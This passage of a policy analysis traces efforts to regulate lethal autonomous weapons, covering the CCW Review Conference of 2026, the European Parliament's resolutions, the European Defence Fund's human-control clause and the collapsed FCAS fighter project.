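This comes close to Dahlmann's standard, because it covers both understanding and intervention. But the prohibition applies only to weapons *completely* outside human control, which hardly any armed force would admit to wanting. The seven states also regarded such weapons as already unlawful, so the prohibition would mainly confirm existing law.

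The other weakness is in the duty to provide a way to switch the weapon off, which applies "unless technically not feasible". Feasibility depends partly on the design. If a manufacturer builds a drone to continue without a radio link, a government could say that deactivation is not feasible while the link is down. The exception gives engineers some influence over how much control the rule requires, although Dahlmann wants the required control to determine the design.

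The working paper also left open whether states should write all this into a treaty. It referred to commitments and to a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that countries with very different aims could accept.

In her 2023 statement to the Bundestag, Dahlmann counted the seven-state paper among several promising proposals in the CCW. She valued them because they translated human control into possible rules and because different groups of states were clearly moving closer together. However, the states had not reached consensus. She noted that a group of 70 states around Austria had already used the UN General Assembly to press for more substantial results in the CCW, implying that they might take the matter to another forum.

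Dahlmann did not think the paper could replace a German concept of human control, since its sponsors had acknowledged that applying it required further work at national level. She also did not consider NATO's efforts sufficient, and called them relatively opaque.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

France continued to prefer the CCW to any other forum. In a working paper, France (2024) argued that completing the CCW process offered the best chance of effective international rules. The Group of Governmental Experts produced a text in September 2026, and the members had a Review Conference at which to decide what to do next. In *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, Travers (2026) described the material put before the conference as a possible basis for a future instrument.

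Germany, France and 48 other states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in three sessions during 2027 and wanted a draft protocol ready for the members' annual meeting that year. A CCW protocol is legally binding on the states that accept it. France had moved far from the position Dahlmann and Dickow described in 2019, and Germany was now campaigning for the binding rules it had earlier put off. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules.

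Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday and by Saturday morning had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they now have until 2028.

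The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was more hopeful in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express. He said the coming work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can regulate. This is essentially the two-tier approach that France, Germany and their partners supported in 2022, so it has survived. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

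Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The 28 states that Dahlmann and Dickow reported earlier had called for a prohibition, so comparing the two figures does not show how much support for a ban has changed. A state can support a binding instrument that prohibits some autonomous weapons and only regulates the rest, as the two-tier approach would.

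The outcome of the conference supports only part of the case for consensus that Dahlmann had made years earlier. She was right to expect that the CCW would not agree on a binding treaty, and even French support has not changed that. But she and her co-authors also hoped that softer methods might win concessions from the major military powers. The members never adopted the declaration that France and Germany proposed in 2017, and nine years later Russia would not even agree to call the talks negotiations. Dahlmann had wanted agreed principles and a commitment to further talks, but the conference produced only the commitment and left the rules undecided.

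This strengthens the argument for a treaty outside the CCW. In 2021 the main disadvantage of such a treaty was that it would give up the chance to influence the great powers, and that chance now looks smaller. But it is unclear how many of the 98 states would join. Some may want a binding instrument only if their rivals accept it too, and France has put much effort into the CCW.

Staying still has a point, because the mandate leaves the instrument's legal force open and the members could adopt a political declaration in 2028. Germany and France would then get roughly what they proposed in 2017, even though both have since begun asking for a binding protocol.

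## The European Parliament, the Defence Fund and the joint combat aircraft

The Franco-German proposal would have carried more weight in Geneva with the support of the whole European Union, which briefly seemed possible in 2018. On 12 September, the European Parliament called on the member states to adopt a Common Position, a foreign policy line that all of them agree on, before the CCW met in November. The Parliament wanted this position to ensure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. It also went further than France and Germany by demanding negotiations on a legally binding ban.

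Six political groups had tabled the text together. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), 566 members voted for it and 47 against, with 73 abstentions. The resolution expressed an opinion and did not bind any government. Member states set EU foreign policy by unanimous agreement, so a single government can block a Common Position.

The Parliament has kept calling for a prohibition, though perhaps a narrower one. Badell and Schmitt (2022), in *Contested views?*, see a softer line in its resolution of January 2021, which accepted autonomous weapons if humans control the selection and engagement of targets. Part of this change may be only in the wording. In 2018 the Parliament had defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons *without* meaningful human control, so the ban it sought never covered weapons under such control. In *What Europe can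 do towards regulating autonomous weapons*, Elizabeth Minor (2021) of the campaign group Article 36 counted both resolutions as support for a treaty.

In February 2022 the Parliament again insisted on negotiations for a binding instrument, this time to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Parliament considers AI strategically important for defence, and one of its committees has warned that the EU could fall behind, but the Parliament still wants to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

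### Why no Common Position followed

Dahlmann and Dickow thought a Common Position could decisively influence the CCW talks, especially if it included proposals for designing human control. They thought the EU could start from the Franco-German paper, expand and sharpen the paper's principle of human control, and then offer it in Geneva as a compromise. In her European Leadership Network commentary, Dahlmann added that the Parliament should use the momentum of its resolution to keep up pressure on the Commission and the member governments in the Council.

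Austria demanded a comprehensive ban, while Britain, then still an EU member, opposed any regulation, so no text could have satisfied both. France and Germany took a middle position with their political declaration.

The EU's diplomats tried roughly what Dahlmann and Dickow recommended. Badell and Schmitt, who interviewed seven diplomats and officials, report that the EU delegation in Geneva backed the Franco-German proposal, hoping to unite the member states behind it. Almost all the member states welcomed the proposal, but they still could not agree on whether to secure human control through a binding rule.

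Member states still disagreed after Britain left the EU in 2020. France treated the declaration as the end point and, with other member states, blocked formal discussions in Brussels. Poland and Hungary moved closer to the United States. Austria, on the opposite side of the debate, resisted even a joint EU commentary on the CCW's eleven guiding principles. It was working in a group with four other member states (Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg) and Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand, and Badell and Schmitt's interviewees said anything with an EU label would have created mistrust between regions.

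This is awkward for Dahlmann's recommendation, because a better text might have produced a compromise on legal form but would not have persuaded governments that thought the EU was the wrong body to present it. Germany, which she wanted to lead in Brussels, was itself working in the group that preferred to stay outside the EU format, although it did start informal talks among the member states in December 2020, during its Council presidency. Some precedent also supports her, since the member states eventually reached common positions on landmines and cluster munitions, at times only at the last minute.

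The EU does have a position at the CCW, but a thin one. Its diplomatic service gives four principles in EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*:

- International law applies to all weapons.
- Humans must decide on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- The CCW is the right forum.
- Policy measures should not hamper civilian research.

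Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, presented this position to the Parliament in September 2018. It goes somewhat further than Dahlmann suggested in her commentary, where she wrote that the EU had no common line beyond the general applicability of humanitarian law. But the principles leave open what control requires and whether states should adopt a binding rule.

Some governments have since moved closer together on that last point. France gave up much of the resistance that had divided it from Austria when it and Germany joined the Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate in October 2026. A Common Position would still need the consent of every member state. Austrian politicians were still asking for one well after Dahlmann had. After the 2024 election, members of the Austrian Parliament tabled a motion urging their government to seek a common Council position in favour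 of a comprehensive ban.

### A clause in the Defence Fund

The Parliament had more influence over spending than over foreign policy, where it could only make requests. The European Defence Fund (EDF) has about €9.5 billion for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. Its rules needed the approval of both the Parliament and the Council, so the Parliament could insist on conditions.

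Dahlmann's two accounts of the early drafts don't quite match. In the 2019 study, she and Dickow describe a first version that explicitly excluded autonomous weapons and a November 2018 version that only referred to international law. In her commentary, the Commission's proposal of June 2018 already has the weaker wording, and the Parliament demanded the explicit exclusion, which the Council and Commission opposed.

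The documents support the commentary. Turek (2024) found in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for Article 36, that the Commission's proposal mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law but is not a rule. The same recital appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund* (November 2018). The recital mentions weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" and makes their eligibility for funding "subject to developments in international law".

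This would have tied EU spending to the Geneva talks. As long as a few states there blocked a rule, the recital would have given the Commission little reason to refuse an application. Members of the Parliament's foreign affairs committee noticed this problem early. Parltrack (2018) records a proposed amendment of 14 September stating that these weapons "should be excluded from Union funding".

In Berlin, the Greens tried to get the German government to push for the same thing. Their Bundestag motion, *Keine Förderung Letaler Autonomer Waffensysteme durch den Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds* ("No funding of lethal autonomous weapon systems by the European Defence Fund"), relied on an article of the constitution that lets the Bundestag state its opinion on EU legislation to the government. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, the Greens wanted the government to make every effort to restore autonomous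 weapons to the list of exclusions. The plenary discussed the motion in November 2018 and referred it to the committees, and it failed in January 2019. Less than a year earlier, the governing parties had promised to work toward outlawing these weapons.

Two months later, negotiators for the Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on an exclusion after all. The European Parliament's *European Defence Fund* (2019) records that the Parliament approved it on 18 April 2019. All 27 member states supported the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 establishing the European Defence Fund* (2021). Article 10(6) bars funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons without the "possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and engaging targets in strikes against people. The consolidated text of December 2025 still contains this clause.

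The Parliament accepted a narrower rule as part of the compromise. Its amendment had covered weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets of any kind, but the final clause covers only strikes against humans. It is unclear whether an attack on a crewed tank counts. The clause also requires only the *possibility* of control, so a weapon with an abort button could qualify even if its users seldom had time to press it. In Dahlmann's terms, the clause deals with control by design but hardly with control in use. Minor warned of such a narrow reading before the regulation took effect and urged the EU to interpret the clause more boldly.

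The regulation also allows funding for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". This exception changes little for a gun that fires only at incoming rockets, since the exclusion doesn't apply to it anyway. It could matter for a defensive system that also fires at people.

Turek nevertheless considers the clause a step forward, because it makes meaningful human control a test in binding law. Some member states had rejected this wording in Geneva. France, for example, complained in 2016 that "meaningful" was too imprecise. The clause applies only to the EU's budget, so a member state may still pay for an excluded weapon itself.

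### How the Commission checks applicants

Dahlmann's criticism changed as the text did. In her commentary she called the weaker draft "problematic and contradictory" as a political message, but conceded that the sums would be relatively small and would hardly affect the development of autonomous weapons. She was mainly concerned about the EU's credibility. In the 2019 study, she and Dickow noted that the March compromise, once adopted, would correspond to the Parliament's call for a ban. By April 2021 her objection was practical. She, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs argued that the fund required human control but nobody had clarified the criteria for checking it, which made the award of money uncertain.

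Under the current procedure, the companies and institutes applying together first assess the ethics of their own project. The Commission screens these assessments with the help of independent experts and examines proposals that raise serious issues more closely. It can write conditions into the funding agreement, and it must reject a proposal that is not ethically acceptable.

According to Turek, the Commission's guidelines of July 2021 require applicants to state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If a system supports human decisions, applicants must explain how people will "maintain meaningful control" over the most important parts of the process. This requirement goes beyond the exclusion clause and also covers the assistance systems that worry Dahlmann and her co-authors.

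The guidelines partly address the 2021 objection by giving officials questions to ask, but they do not define which answers are good enough. If an applicant wrote that an operator approves every target, the official would still have to judge whether 10 seconds and a filtered image make that approval meaningful. In 2024 Turek recommended that EDF officials attend the international talks and explain how they apply the test, which suggests that the Commission had not published a clear standard.

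ENAAT (2025), a network of groups campaigning against the arms trade, is much harsher, calling the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". It also criticises the lack of transparency, a concern it says the European Ombudsman and several members of the Parliament share, and notes that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call. That figure concerns exclusions under the EU's general financial rules, so it doesn't show how officials treated autonomous weapons. The complaint about transparency is more convincing, because outsiders cannot tell whether a test works without seeing it applied.

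Badell and Schmitt thought the screening might even become a blueprint for an international mechanism, but the Commission would first have to disclose far more about the screening. The fund's rules apply only until the end of 2027, and Taylor (2026), in *EDF 2.0*, treats the shape of later EU research funding as an open question. To keep the exclusion, legislators would have to write it into whatever programme comes next.

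### The case for restraint

Some governments oppose stricter rules without wanting autonomous weapons, because they worry that a broad ban would restrict civilian work. The methods that help a drone recognise a vehicle are also useful in cars and industrial robots. According to an ECFR commentary, the EU delegation told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "our work should not hamper progress in civilian research and development" and mentioned robotics as an industry to protect. The commentary suggests that some countries also wanted to keep certain military uses of AI open.

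Dahlmann and Dickow accept that strict trade controls could hold back useful civilian technology and that a ban on development might too, so they consider limits on use more practical. Yet they recommend that the EU fund no research that contributes "indirectly or directly" to autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this would exclude a lot of research, since better sensors or navigation software could contribute indirectly to almost any weapon. Their other proposal, to fund research into keeping such systems under human control while preserving their military benefits, is easier to reconcile with their concern for civilian technology.

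The civilian argument is weak against the clause that the EU actually adopted, because the fund pays for defence projects and the clause excludes only certain lethal weapons. The industrial argument is stronger. The fund exists to make European defence companies more competitive and Europe less dependent on others, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made both aims more urgent. A European company that must design for human control could be slower than a competitor that does not have to. But the European company's customers include armed forces whose governments say they insist on such control, so a clear requirement could also keep it from developing something they will not buy.

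### The combat aircraft and its missing standard

European governments needed a common standard most urgently for FCAS, the planned French, German and Spanish combat aircraft with uncrewed companions. In 2021, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs wrote that the partners had not yet agreed on the requirements for its autonomous functions or on how independently these could act. They argued that further development depended on a shared understanding of how much human control was essential.

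The difficulty was practical as well as diplomatic. If one air force allowed an uncrewed aircraft to keep searching for targets after losing contact with the pilot and another did not, the manufacturers would have to build different versions or let each country switch the function on and off. Joint missions would also be harder to plan. The partners also started from different positions. According to Badell and Schmitt, France spoke in Geneva of responsible human "command" and its defence ministry did not rule out autonomous systems under human control, while Germany spoke of "effective human control".

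The three governments came closest to a common standard in the seven-state paper of 2022, which they all sponsored outside the FCAS project. Its conditions for human control were a reasonable starting point for an aircraft, but there is no public sign that the partners made them binding requirements for FCAS.

Berlin and Paris abandoned the joint combat aircraft on 8 June 2026, according to *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*, an AFP story in Space War. AFP attributed the collapse to months of tension between the main manufacturers, Airbus and the French company Dassault. The lack of an agreement on autonomy had been a problem, but it does not seem to have caused the collapse.

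Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, formed an alliance called "Team Gen 6" that same week to build a replacement. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026 and that German and Spanish companies want their governments to keep paying for the technology. By the autumn, Airbus was still pressing Berlin and Madrid to decide on a new partnership, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*.

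A new aircraft would raise the same question about its uncrewed companions, probably with fewer governments involved. If Germany leads the project, its defence ministry's rules on human control will matter more than they did in FCAS.
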